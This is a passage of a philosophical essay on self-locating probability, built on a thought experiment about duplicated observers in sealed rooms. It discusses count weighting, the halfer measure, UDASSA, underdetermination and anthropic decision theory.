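Ada and Ben could also learn the number of rooms from records made by someone outside. Suppose the building has a deed, an electricity bill and a surveyor's report. Each is right with probability 0.95, whether there is one room or ten, and their errors are independent. All the screens again show the same tosses, now along with the three records.

A record that reads "ten rooms" has probability 0.95 if there are ten and 0.05 if there is one, so it multiplies the odds of ten rooms by 19. Three such records multiply them by 19³, or 6,859:

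| Records that read "ten rooms" | Factor | Ada's credence in ten rooms | Ben's credence in ten rooms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.679 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 361 | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 0.9999 | 0.9987 | 0.001 |

The Adas in a ten-room world all read the same three records, so they are still perfect duplicates, yet each of them can become almost certain that there are ten rooms. They can learn this from the records because the probability of the records depends on the number of rooms. They couldn't learn it from the tosses because the tosses had the same probability with one room as with ten, not because their experiences matched perfectly.

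Ada and Ben multiply their odds by the same factors, so his odds are a ninth of hers in every row. After three records, her odds are 6,859 to 1 and his are about 762 to 1. Their credences are close only because both are close to 1. These odds also depend on the records being independent. If the surveyor and the electricity company had both copied the number from the deed, the three records together would have multiplied the odds by only 19.

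With an endless supply of independent records, the share that read "ten rooms" would tend to 95 percent if there are ten rooms and to 5 percent if there is one, so someone who saw all the records could identify the number of rooms. Step 3 of the Blackwell–Dubins proof would then hold for the number of rooms as well as for the tosses, and Ada and Ben would be certain that their opinions about both would merge.

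This assumes that they agree about how reliable the records are. If they weren't sure whether the records were right 95 percent of the time or only 5 percent, a long run in which 95 percent read "ten rooms" would fit both ten rooms with good records and one room with bad ones. The signals in Acemoglu and colleagues' example caused permanent disagreement in the same way.

### Duplicates outside the records

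Even perfectly reliable records can cover only part of the world. Suppose there may be a second building that the deed, the bill and the survey don't cover. It would have ten more rooms, with an Ada and a Ben in each, and its screens would show the same tosses and the same three records. On the halfer measure, Ada's credence is 0.5 that there is one room, 0.45 that there are exactly ten, and 0.05 that there are ten recorded rooms and ten unrecorded ones.

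After three records that read "ten rooms", Ada's credence is about 0.9 in exactly ten rooms and about 0.1 in twenty, the hypothesis that includes a second building. The odds between ten and twenty are still 9 to 1 because both hypotheses predict the records equally well. But the records have nearly eliminated the one-room hypothesis, so her credence in the second building has doubled. A survey could settle whether the second building exists, but Ada could then ask about a third building that no survey covers.

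Adding the second building doesn't change the probability of anything Ada could observe. This makes it harder to rule out than a theory that people protect from contrary evidence by changing some other assumption. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that people can protect any theory this way, but Bostrom points out that this shows only that the theory is logically compatible with the evidence. The evidence may still be much less probable on that theory than on its rivals.

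Conditioning on her own observations doesn't help Ada here, though the same method lets us test theories of a very large universe. The second building adds equal numbers of Adas and Bens, so every share stays the same.

The records can therefore identify a copy count only among the hypotheses being considered. Ada and Ben first considered two possibilities, one room or ten, and three good records are enough to decide between those. If they also consider the second building possible, and Ben thinks it more likely than Ada does, the same records will leave them disagreeing about whether there are ten rooms or twenty.

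## Where credence in a copy count can come from

Ada and Ben cannot observe whether an unrecorded second building exists, yet each has some credence that it does. If they have no records and every screen shows the same tosses, they also cannot observe whether there is one room or ten, which was their original disagreement. If their credences are more than guesses, something other than the stream must support them. Some proposals constrain how confident Ada should be that there are ten rooms, while others constrain only how confident she should be that a particular room is hers, given that there are ten.

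### Known chances

Suppose Ada and Ben learn that the builder tossed a fair coin and built one room after heads and ten after tails. It seems that both should now have a credence of 1/2 in ten rooms, because someone who knows that an event has a chance of 1/2, and knows nothing about how it turned out, should have a credence of 1/2 in it. Ben would then have to abandon his credence of 0.1, and the disagreement would end.

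The difficulty is that Ada may already know something about how the coin landed. She exists, and tails produces ten times as many Adas as heads. The obvious answer follows from Barlow's Principal Principle, which conflicts with indifference and equivalent information whenever the number of insiders can vary. Barlow proves this in a few lines. Let X be the number of insiders, and suppose there is certain to be at least one. Indifference and equivalent information together give any claim F about the world the probability E[1_F X] / E[X]. The Principal Principle requires this to equal the ordinary probability P(F). If F is the claim that X = k, for some k with positive probability, then

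k × P(X = k) / E[X] = P(X = k), and so E[X] = k

E[X] is a single number, so only one value of k is possible. In the sealed room the expected number of Adas is 5.5, which is neither 1 nor 10.

Suppose the builder instead opens room 1 on Monday and tosses the coin that night. After tails, the builder opens nine more rooms on Tuesday and replays Monday's tosses on their screens. Ada now learns that she is in room 1 and that it is still Monday afternoon. As with the number on the door, this lowers her credence in ten rooms from 1/2 to 1/11 on the halfer measure, although nobody has tossed the coin yet and she knows it is fair. With count weighting, her credence ends at 1/2. Ada can therefore match the coin's chance before she learns her room number or afterwards, but not both. Barlow proves that, in experiments that unfold in order like this one, equivalent information amounts to requiring insiders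 to give future random events their objective chances.

In the 2026 draft *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues describe a way to soften this conflict. They begin with an ur-prior, the credences a person should have before taking any evidence into account, even the fact that they exist. Ada's ur-prior gives each world 1/2, matching the coin's chance. In the ten-room world, it gives 1/20 to her being in each room. In the one-room world, it gives 1/20 to her being in the only room and 9/20 to her not existing. Taking her existence into account removes the 9/20 and raises her credence in ten rooms to 10/11. Learning that she is in room 1 then leaves 1/20 for each world, so her credence in ten rooms returns to 1/2. This requires Ada to treat her own existence as something that might not have happened, although both worlds were certain to contain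 an Ada.

The problem remains if Ada claims to know only that someone has her evidence. Dogramaci and colleagues use the name Evidence Irrelevance for the principle that "I have this evidence" and "somebody has this evidence" support the same conclusions about the world. Hartle and Srednicki's original rule followed this principle. Since somebody has Ada's evidence however the coin lands, the principle keeps her credence in tails at 1/2. But she must divide that 1/2 among ten rooms, whereas all of her credence in heads goes to room 1. Unless she gives the other nine rooms no credence, learning that she is in room 1 will raise her credence in heads above 1/2, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Dogramaci and colleagues prove more generally that an ur-prior must violate Evidence Irrelevance if it matches the chances at both stages and gives every possible observer some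 credence.

### Simplicity

Often nobody knows of any chance process that fixed the number of copies. A popular alternative is to give more credence to worlds with shorter descriptions. The two programs used earlier are 100 and 112 bits long, which makes the odds 4,096 to 1 against ten rooms. Ada and Ben would both have a credence of 0.00024 in ten rooms if they used the same universal machine.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) tries to justify favoring short programs without assuming that the world is simple. Under its universal self-sampling assumption, each universe is a program of at most some large length, and we are equally likely to be in any universe that matches our observations so far. Most of these programs are padded versions of short ones because, as with Solomonoff's prior, shorter programs can be padded in more ways. The same conclusion holds with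 unequal weights if we choose a length first and then a program of that length, as long as the probability falls more slowly than exponentially with length.

The argument replaces a preference for simple worlds with an assumption that all programs on a list are equally likely, and someone who doubts the preference can doubt the assumption too. The odds between one room and ten also still depend on the choice of machine, however many tosses Ada sees.

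A description of a world with ten Adas also leaves open which of them is having the experience. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, combined Solomonoff's universal distribution with an "absolute self selection assumption", which applies to single moments of an observer's experience. In this combination, known as UDASSA, every pattern of information has a measure, which is its probability under the universal distribution, and you are more likely to be a pattern with a high measure. *Summary of UDASSA* says that most of the measure of observers like us probably comes from programs with two parts. One part creates a universe and the other gives an observer's address in it, so a longer address lowers the observer's measure, as does a more complicated universe.

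Exact copies add measure on this view, but how much they add depends on the addresses. Suppose that 100 and 112 bits now cover only the two worlds, and that the address of an Ada takes further bits. Three ways of writing addresses give different answers:

| How programs address the rooms | Factor in favor of ten rooms | Ada's credence in ten rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A four-bit number for every room, in both worlds | 10 | 0.0024 |
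| Shorter addresses for lower numbers, in both worlds | 1.8 | 0.00044 |
| Only as many bits as each world needs | 1 | 0.00024 |

With four-bit numbers, locating each of the ten Adas takes as many bits as locating the lone Ada, so the ten together have ten times her weight, which gives count weighting. In the last row, the lone Ada needs no address. In the ten-room world, six rooms can have three-bit addresses and four can have four-bit addresses, for a total weight of 6/8 + 4/16 = 1. The ten Adas together then have the same weight as the lone Ada, as on the halfer measure.

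The middle row uses a standard code in which room 1 takes one bit and room 10 takes seven. With this code, if Ada knew there were ten rooms, she would think herself 64 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. This is hard to believe, since the woman in room 10 has the same experiences and is just as real. A defender can reply that unequal weights are unavoidable with infinitely many copies, because equal credences would add up to either zero or infinity. But that doesn't justify using unequal weights for ten rooms, or basing them on the length of a numeral.

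### Count weighting

Count weighting brings Ada's credence in ten rooms to 0.91 by adjusting her prior odds, so it can't be the only source of that credence.

The best argument for count weighting is that people who share all their information should agree. Barlow discusses an example by the philosopher John Pittard in which four people go to sleep and experimenters choose one of them at random as the Waker. Three times in the night they wake the Waker together with one of the others, a different one each time, and everyone forgets each waking. Suppose Ann and Beth find themselves awake together. By symmetry, each should think that they are equally likely to be the Waker, and count weighting gives this answer. On the halfer measure, each has a credence of 1/4 that she is the Waker and 3/4 that the other one is, so they still disagree after telling each other everything they know.

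The main objection to count weighting is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose a universe contains either N observers or a much larger number, M, with equal prior probability. Under count weighting, the probability of the smaller universe is N/(M + N), while under the halfer measure it is 1/2. If M is large enough, count weighting implies that any observation favoring the smaller universe is probably an experimental error.

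The sealed room shows how strongly this can make an observer resist contrary evidence. Suppose there is either one room or a trillion, with even prior odds, and Ada reads independent records that are each right 95 percent of the time. Each record that reads "one room" divides the odds of a trillion rooms by 19. After nine such records, Ada would still favor a trillion rooms by about 3 to 1.

This stubbornness has a justification if a coin decided between the two worlds. Over many repetitions of the arrangement, nine records in a row would rarely all be wrong, but each time they were, a trillion Adas would be misled. About three quarters of all the Adas who read nine such records would be in trillion-room worlds. The justification is much weaker if the alternatives are two theories of physics, because no process repeatedly produces universes that obey one theory or the other. Ćirković, in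 *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, examines several arguments for count weighting and finds each flawed or inconclusive. Barlow thinks halfers face the more immediate problems. The case of Ann and Beth supports Barlow when known chances determine the number of observers, but it doesn't show how to compare rival theories.

### Chance outcomes and rival theories

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) propose a compromise in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*. They weight universes by their number of observers when a single theory assigns chances to those universes, but not when comparing theories.

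In their example, a theory allows two universes, with chances of 1/3 and 2/3. The first contains one observer in your present subjective state, meaning one who believes everything you now believe about yourself and your surroundings. The second contains two. The observer in the first universe will have a heart attack within a day, as will one of the two in the second. To find your own risk, Azhar and colleagues imagine a long list of universes generated by the theory. In 300 universes there would be about 100 of the first kind, with 100 such observers, and 200 of the second kind, with 400. Of these 500 observers, 100 + 200 = 300 will have a heart attack, so your risk is 60 percent. Weighting the universes by their chances alone would give 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 67 percent.

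They derive this weighting from two assumptions. They number the observers in your state within each universe. The first assumption is that if you knew which universe was real, you should think yourself equally likely to have any of its numbers. The second is that if you knew your number but not the universe, you should use the theory's chances, leaving out universes with too few observers to include that number. Suppose the theory gives equal chances to two universes, one with a million observers in your state and one with a single such observer. If you learned that your number was 1, the two universes would be equally probable. But you had only a one-in-a-million chance of being number 1 in the larger universe, so before you learn your number, the larger universe must be a million times as probable as the smaller one. Halfers would reject the second assumption for the same reason they reject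 equivalent information.

Azhar and colleagues regard it as absurd to apply the same weighting between theories, because anyone could then make a theory more credible just by adding a colossal number of observers to it. They leave the prior probabilities of theories open and say there are "no firm rules" for choosing them.

Their compromise makes Ada's credence depend on how the number of rooms came about. In each row of this table, her credence in ten rooms is 1/2 before she weights by observers:

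| What Ada thinks fixed the number of rooms | Her credence in ten rooms after weighting |
|---|---|
| One of two laws, each with credence 1/2: always one room, or always ten | 0.50 |
| One of two chance processes, each with credence 1/2: ten rooms have a chance of 0.1, or of 0.9 | 0.76 |
| A single chance process that gives ten rooms a chance of 0.5 | 0.91 |

In the second row, weighting within each theory gives ten rooms probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.99, and the average is 0.76.

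Azhar and colleagues could defend these differences by saying that a credence of 1/2 is not a chance of 1/2. If a builder kept tossing a fair coin, ten elevenths of all the Adas would end up in ten-room worlds. No such proportion follows from Ada's being undecided between two laws. The distinction is therefore principled, but it has large consequences. If physicists found that the two supposedly rival laws were equally likely outcomes of one earlier random event, Ada would have to raise her odds of ten rooms from 1:1 to 10:1. With a trillion rooms, the same discovery would raise her odds to a trillion to one, which is the conclusion that Azhar and colleagues call absurd when the alternatives are rival theories. The compromise restricts the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning to cases of chance, but Ada can't tell from the tosses whether hers is such a case.

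### Which copy am I?

Srednicki and Hartle's xerographic distribution gives only the probability that we are each copy of our data. They suggest choosing a prior for the theory and a prior for the distribution independently, then multiplying the two. Any credence about how many copies exist comes from the prior for the theory, which the distribution doesn't constrain.

Experience can test such a distribution if the copies have different futures. Srednicki and Hartle consider a theory on which one ordinary observer and many Boltzmann brains have our data. Boltzmann brains form by random fluctuation and have false memories. If we are equally likely to be any of these observers, we should expect our surroundings to stop making sense within seconds. When our surroundings keep making sense, we can reject the theory combined with equal probabilities, but not the same theory combined with the assumption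 that we are the ordinary observer. In the sealed room, experience can't test the distribution because every Ada has the same future.

Azhar and colleagues object that freedom to choose the distribution would protect almost any theory from refutation. In a large enough universe, some observers whose other data match ours will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 5 degrees. By assuming that we are among them, we could make 5 degrees the theory's prediction. Srednicki and Hartle could answer that such a contrived distribution deserves a very low prior. But then they need a reason to think some distributions more plausible than others, and the obvious candidate is the principle that all the copies should be treated alike.

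To support equal treatment, Azhar and colleagues imagine five clones in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. Each clone also has a second number from 1 to 5, assigned at random. The clones know neither number and can bet on both, losing $1 for a wrong guess and winning $10 for a right one. If every clone is then cloned in the same way and the bets are repeated, 99.77 percent of the clones alive after 100 rounds will have made money on either kind of number. Azhar and colleagues conclude that a clone should treat the two numbers the same way.

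In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that rationality requires this. Adlam distinguishes superficial self-locating uncertainty from the pure kind. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only the superficial kind, because each answer belongs to a different possible world and biological processes determine which is correct. Elga's villain, who wonders whether he is the original or the duplicate, has the pure kind, because both men exist in the same world and no physical process put him into one of them. Adlam thinks there may be a rationally compelling way to distribute credence over whole worlds, but that a person is free to divide credence within a world in any way that obeys the laws of probability.

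Adlam also uses bets in an argument about five copies of a person who spend a year in comas. Experimenters give the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and feed each copy in proportion to its number. When the copies wake, before they can notice how heavy they are, each bets on its own number. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they care about each copy's winnings in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10, as long as the copy with that number has more than twice the mass of a copy numbered 1. Adlam concludes that such credences work like a "caring measure", which records how much a person values what happens to each copy. The choice of goal determines the credences here, whereas people betting on an ordinary coin also need to find out how the coin behaves.

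Adlam's distinction also separates the two numbers in the cloning case. A clone who thought room 3 much more likely than the others would still have a credence of 1/5 in each random number, because each room had a 1/5 chance of receiving it. The clone's credence in a creation number, however, is the weight the clone gives to the corresponding room. The betting argument therefore shows that equal weights serve the clones well as a group, but not that a clone with unequal weights is making a mistake. Equal weights still seem the sensible default for perfect duplicates, who have no reason to favor one room over another.

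### Bias against deceived observers

Boltzmann brains provide a reason to favor some copies over others. Suppose good evidence supports a cosmology in which most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. If you are indifferent among those observers, you have to either reject the cosmology despite the evidence or conclude that you are probably suffering a massive hallucination. Dogramaci and colleagues therefore explore center bias, where a center is a person at a time in a possible world. Someone with this bias gives a deceived center less credence than an undeceived one in the same world, by a fixed discount factor.

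Whether the bias affects Ada's credence about the number of rooms depends on the rule it modifies. Suppose that in the ten-room world nine of the Adas are copies made last night, with false memories of a childhood. If false memories count as deception and the discount factor is 0.1, the ten Adas have a total weight of 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9. With count weighting, the bias then lowers the credence in ten rooms from about 0.91 to 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. That credence stays at 0.5 under the halfer measure, where the bias only makes Ada more confident that she is the original.

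The bias causes problems even for people who have no duplicates. Suppose you are about to open your eyes and expect to see a red wall, but you give a 1 percent chance that the wall is white and trick lighting makes it look red. Before you open your eyes, you are not deceived either way. Afterwards, you are deceived if the lighting is a trick, so the bias cuts the weight of that possibility by nine tenths and your credence in it falls to about 0.1 percent. You could therefore know in advance that just looking would make you more confident that the lighting was normal.

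Dogramaci and colleagues consider discounting a person's whole life if they are ever deceived, which removes the predictable change. But suppose a fair coin will decide whether Harry and Sally both die or both live, and Harry will have a hallucination if they live. Harry then counts for less in the world where they survive, so with a discount factor of 0.1, each of them should have a credence of about 0.65 before the toss that they will die. Dogramaci and colleagues also find it hard to define deception without circularity, because the natural definition refers to a person's rational credences, which the bias is supposed to determine. They don't choose between bias and indifference. On present evidence, bias seems to avoid one unwelcome conclusion about Boltzmann brains but lead to several about ordinary coins and walls.

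### How the division among rooms can affect the count

The proposals differ in which of Ada's two questions they address:

| Proposal | How many rooms are there? | Which room is mine, if there are ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal Principle | The known chance, if there is one | No constraint |
| Shorter descriptions | Fixed by the choice of machine | No constraint |
| UDASSA | Fixed by the choice of machine | Shorter addresses are more likely |
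| Count weighting | Multiplies the prior odds by 10 | All equally likely |
| Azhar and colleagues | Multiplies the odds by 10 within a theory only | All equally likely |
| Xerographic distribution | No constraint | An assumption to test with a theory |
| Adlam | May have a rational answer | No constraint |
| Center bias with count weighting | Deceived Adas add less | Deceived Adas are less likely |
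| Center bias with the halfer measure | No constraint | Deceived Adas are less likely |

The two questions are separate only while Ada's door stays shut. Suppose her credence in ten rooms is 1/2, and let s be the share of it that she gives to being in room 1. If she opens the door and reads the number 1, her credence in ten rooms becomes

0.5s / (0.5s + 0.5) = s / (1 + s)

With equal shares, s is 0.1 and Ada's credence is 1/11. With the UDASSA code that favors low numbers, s is about 0.56 and her credence is about 0.36. If she may choose any s from 0 to 1, as Adlam's view allows, her credence can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

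Adlam favors the double-halfer position, on which Ada's credence in ten rooms would stay at 1/2 even after she read the number. As Barlow points out for Sleeping Beauty, this is consistent with ordinary conditional probability only if the person was already certain of being at the first location. Ada would need s = 1, ruling out the other nine rooms before she opened the door.

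## Whether the remaining disagreement is about anything, and when it changes a choice

None of the proposed sources of credence forces Ada and Ben to agree about the number of rooms. A skeptic might say this is because there is nothing to be right about. If the one-room and ten-room hypotheses predict exactly the same tosses, perhaps they are one hypothesis worded in two ways, and neither Ada's 0.5 nor Ben's 0.1 is a credence in anything.

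### The no-content objection

The objection assumes that a hypothesis has no content beyond its consequences for observation. W. V. Quine held a version of this view. As Magnus (2004) explains in *Reckoning the Shape of Everything*, Quine counted two theories as one if they have the same empirical consequences and each can be translated into the other.

Someone outside the rooms could tell the hypotheses apart by observation. A builder who walked along the corridor would find one door if N = 1 and ten if N = 10. The hypotheses are observationally equivalent only for the people inside. A defender of the objection could insist that only Ada's own observations give the claim its meaning for her. But a note from the builder reading "ten rooms" would plainly answer her question, which that view has to deny.

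This reply needs someone who could do the counting, but Magnus describes a case in which nobody could, because it would require standing outside the universe. A traveler flies away from Earth in a straight line and eventually reaches a planet that matches Earth in every detail. Space may be finite and close up on itself, in which case the traveler has come home. Or it may be twice as large and contain two matching Earths, each of which has just sent a rocket to the other. The traveler could go back and ask whether people there saw the rocket arrive, but they would have seen a rocket arrive in either case.

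Magnus argues that the usual notion of empirical equivalence can't describe this problem. If observation sentences are about things people can get their hands on, the two theories disagree about "Here is Earth," which is true on arrival in the smaller universe and false in the larger. By Quine's test, they are the same theory. Neither account makes them distinct theories with the same observable consequences, yet the traveler seems to face a real question with no way to answer it. Magnus therefore defines underdetermination as a situation in which scientists can't responsibly choose between theories.

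"There are at least two Earths" means that there is an Earth x and an Earth y, and x is not y. Without a word for identity, we can't even state how the two theories differ. An objector who says they don't differ must therefore deny the difference between one thing and two things exactly alike. This is hard to accept for the sealed rooms, because they stand at different distances from the street whether or not anyone measures them. It is easier to accept for a universe that repeats perfectly, where every Earth has the same surroundings. Leibniz held that no two things share all their properties, so a follower of his could say that the larger universe is only the smaller one described twice.

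Most duplicates that nobody could count are more like the rooms. Suppose the builder dies and the corridor collapses, so that no one can ever count the rooms again. It would be strange if that turned ten people into one, or if there were no longer a fact about how many there were. Distant duplicates whose wider surroundings differ from ours are in the same position, except that nobody could ever have counted them. The objection therefore seems to fail, except perhaps for perfectly repeating universes. Hartle and Srednicki's claim that two theories are indistinguishable on our data is about evidence, and the theories can still differ in content.

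### Earman's anti-realist argument

Some philosophers of science hold the more moderate view that theories that go beyond the observable have content, but the evidence doesn't entitle us to believe them. Earman (1993) argued for such a view in *Underdetermination, Realism, and Reason*, on the grounds that evidence can't always distinguish between rival theories. He aimed to show that skepticism about theories need not spread to claims about observable things.

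The argument uses two ways in which evidence might distinguish hypotheses. The hypotheses may have different consequences that someone could check. Or every world in which one is true may differ in some piece of evidence from every world in which the other is true, which is close to Gaifman and Snir's condition that evidence separate the worlds. For example, suppose there is an endless list of named people, and each piece of evidence reports whether one of them has written to another. "Everyone has written to someone" and "someone has written to nobody" have no consequences that anyone could check with finitely many reports. But any world of the first kind differs from any world of the second in at least one report, so the complete set of reports would determine which hypothesis is true.

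Earman proved that theoretical hypotheses can't be rescued in this way. If two of them have the same observable consequences, then some world where one is true has all the same evidence as some world where the other is true, so no method of inquiry could get the right answer in both.

Douven and Horsten (1998), in *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability*, objected that the comparison is unfair because Earman counts even complicated generalizations as evidence in the theorem, but only reports about named individuals in the example about observable things (here, the letters). Yet anyone who sees that Ann has written to Bob has also seen that someone has written to someone. If that counts as evidence, the example fails, since "everyone has written to someone" implies it and the rival hypothesis doesn't.

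Douven and Horsten repaired the framework by requiring the same minimum of evidence throughout. They proved that evidence always separates rival observational hypotheses if everything in the world has a name. They also proved that evidence fails to separate large classes of theoretical hypotheses. Their argument supports Earman's conclusion more directly than the original did, because it doesn't assume that there are interesting rival theories with the same observable consequences.

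In this framework, whether a copy count is observational or theoretical depends on whose evidence we consider. The builder can name every room, so the number of rooms is an observational matter for him or her. Ada's evidence includes only tosses, so "there are ten rooms" is a theoretical hypothesis for her, and no method based on the tosses can reliably assess it. Unlike electrons, the rooms are visible to anyone in the corridor. Skepticism about what lies beyond the evidence therefore extends to some ordinary visible objects, if they are somewhere we can't look.

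But Earman's standard is stricter than that of the convergence theorems, because it requires a reliable method to succeed in every possible world, not just with probability one. Suppose Ada wants to know whether a coin's bias is 0.65 or 0.35. Every sequence of tosses is possible on both hypotheses, so no method is reliable in the strict sense, but she will learn the answer with probability one. Douven and Horsten report that Earman settles for an "almost sure" kind of reliability in the observational example. If we apply that weaker standard to theories too, Ada can learn the bias but still can't learn the number of rooms.

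In *Bayes and Beyond* (1997), Geoffrey Hellman compared the conditions of the merging theorems with the thesis that evidence underdetermines theory, and found significant limits on where the theorems apply. They don't apply to copy counts, but it doesn't follow that Ada and Ben's question is empty or that all answers to it are equally reasonable.

Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, draws a similar distinction. Some spacetimes are so alike that no amount of observation would let anyone deduce which of them is ours. Norton argues that this doesn't show that evidence underdetermines theory, because it barely affects the inductive considerations we use to choose between theories. Patrick (2024), in *Cosmic Topology, Underdetermination, and Spatial Infinity*, likewise holds that observation leaves the overall shape of space open but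 that there can be reasons to prefer some answers. Magnus gives a reason against endless repetition, which is that it would need a special law or special initial conditions to keep the copies matching. This is little help to Ben, since a single cable could keep ten screens matching.

### Bets, buttons and the number of copies

Even an unanswerable question can matter in practice. Magnus's traveler lands on a planet, finds a house just like home, unlocks the door and goes to bed. If the planet is Earth, the bed is the traveler's own, but otherwise the residents have grounds for an arrest. The residents must decide what to do without knowing whether this is the planet the traveler left.

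Most of Ada's choices aren't like this. Suppose an act's payoff u depends only on the tosses x that she will see. Since x has the same probability for every N, the expected payoff is

Σ P(N) Σ P(x) u(x) = Σ P(x) u(x)

Before the first toss, a ticket that pays Ada $1 for heads is worth about 11 cents to her whether there is one room or ten.

Ada and Ben can bet on the number of rooms, but the bet can pay out only after someone counts the rooms and announces the result. A ticket that pays $1 if N = 10 is worth 50 cents to Ada and 10 cents to Ben, so if she buys it from him for 30 cents, each expects to gain 20 cents. The announcement is new evidence, like the deed or the surveyor's report, and it ends the disagreement as well as the bet. If nobody will ever count the rooms, the ticket will never pay and is worth nothing to either of them.

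The number of copies can affect a choice without ever being revealed if the stakes grow with it. Suppose each Ada has a button. Pressing it costs her 1 unit of well-being and gives 0.3 units to every Ada, including herself, in a way that none of them can notice. Each Ben has a similar button for the Bens. Both care about all their copies equally and add up the gains and losses, so one press is worth

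0.3N − 1

Pressing the button loses 0.7 if there is one room and gains 2 if there are ten. On the halfer measure, Ada expects (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5 copies. She values a press at 0.65, so she presses the button. Ben expects (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 copies. He values a press at −0.43, so he doesn't. A million tosses would bring their forecasts of the coin very close together, but each would still make the same choice about the button.

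With count weighting, Ada's credence in ten rooms is 10/11 and Ben's is 10/19. Ada now expects about 9.2 copies and Ben about 5.7, so pressing is worth about 1.75 to her and 0.72 to him. They still disagree about the number of rooms, but both press because their credences are now above 0.26, the level at which pressing becomes worthwhile.

### Linked decisions

These calculations count the effects of only one press, but the copies have the same information and reason identically, so if one Ben presses, they all do. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that credences alone therefore can't determine what someone in Ben's position should do. The answer also depends on whether they take their copies' decisions into account and how they value what happens to those copies.

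Causal decision theory tells Ben to consider only what his own press would cause. Evidential decision theory lets him treat his decision as evidence about what the other Bens will do. Suppose he takes the evidential approach and keeps the halfer's credence of 0.1. With one room, pressing still loses 0.7. With ten, there are ten presses worth 2 each, for a total of 20. The expected total is

(0.9 × −0.7) + (0.1 × 20) = 1.37

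Ben should now press, although his credence in ten rooms hasn't changed. Dividing 1.37 by the 1.9 copies he expects gives 0.72, the value of a single press under count weighting. The results match exactly because both methods give the ten-room world ten times as much weight. Count weighting applies the factor of 10 to Ben's credence, and the linked calculation applies it to the number of presses.

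| Method | Value of pressing for Ada | Value of pressing for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer measure, own press only | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| Count weighting, own press only | 1.75 | 0.72 |
| Halfer measure, all presses, total gain | 9.65 | 1.37 |
| Halfer measure, all presses, average gain per copy | 0.65 | −0.43 |

Using both methods would count the factor twice. Someone whose credence in ten rooms was 0.01 before count weighting would then press, even though that original credence gives an expected total loss of about 0.49 from everyone's presses.

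Armstrong generalizes the match by claiming that an evidential decision theorist who is a halfer usually acts like a causal decision theorist who uses count weighting. In the online discussion *Anthropics*, Armstrong agrees that the match is exact only if the halfer divides credence among the people whose decisions are linked. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) uses similar pairings to define two kinds of equilibrium strategy, which coincide in games where a player can't face the same decision twice without realizing it.

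Armstrong's own proposal, anthropic decision theory, avoids self-locating probabilities altogether. It uses the ordinary probability of each world, treats the copies' decisions as linked, and picks the policy with the best expected result. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the results of her wakings, the policy of buying is worth

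½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she averages over her wakings instead, the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should buy only below £1/2, like a halfer. Her betting behavior therefore can't tell us which probability she accepts unless we also know what she cares about.

The same reasoning applies to the Presumptuous Philosopher. A philosopher who cares only about personal winnings should bet on the larger universe at even odds. If the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many copies, one who cares about the copies' total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because they would all win together. Armstrong sees nothing paradoxical in this. The reasoning explains the bets but doesn't settle how confident the philosopher should be that the universe is large.

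Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that, to a limited extent, we can find the right credence by asking which one leads to the best results. In decisions where the effects of separate acts add together, a causal decision theorist who is a thirder always maximizes the expected total, but a halfer sometimes doesn't. In the button case, for example, Ben's refusal under the halfer measure gives up an expected total of 1.37.

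In other decisions, acting on correct credences can lead to worse results than acting on absurd ones. In one of Conitzer's examples, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, forgetting the earlier wakings. She receives $200 in total if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right now always gains her $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although she would have received $200 by always pressing Left. Conitzer then adds a coin toss with a 99 percent chance of leading to this game and a 1 percent chance of leading to one that pays for pressing Left. A Beauty who mistakenly reversed the two probabilities would press Left and earn more on average, but nobody would conclude that her credences were correct.

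Evidential reasoning avoids that trap, but Conitzer (2015), *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs bets that guarantee a loss for evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires one decision to be evidence about others made with different but symmetric information. Perfect duplicates always have the same information, so their linked decisions alone don't expose Ada or Ben to this guaranteed loss.

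Linking also doesn't remove the need for a prior. Armstrong's theory starts from probabilities of worlds that everyone accepts, such as 1/2 for a fair coin, but Ada and Ben have no such probability for the number of rooms. If each press gave every copy 0.15 units instead of 0.3, pressing would be worth about 2.08 to Ada and −0.27 to Ben in the linked calculation. She would press and he would not, because her prior credence in ten rooms is 0.5 and his is 0.1.
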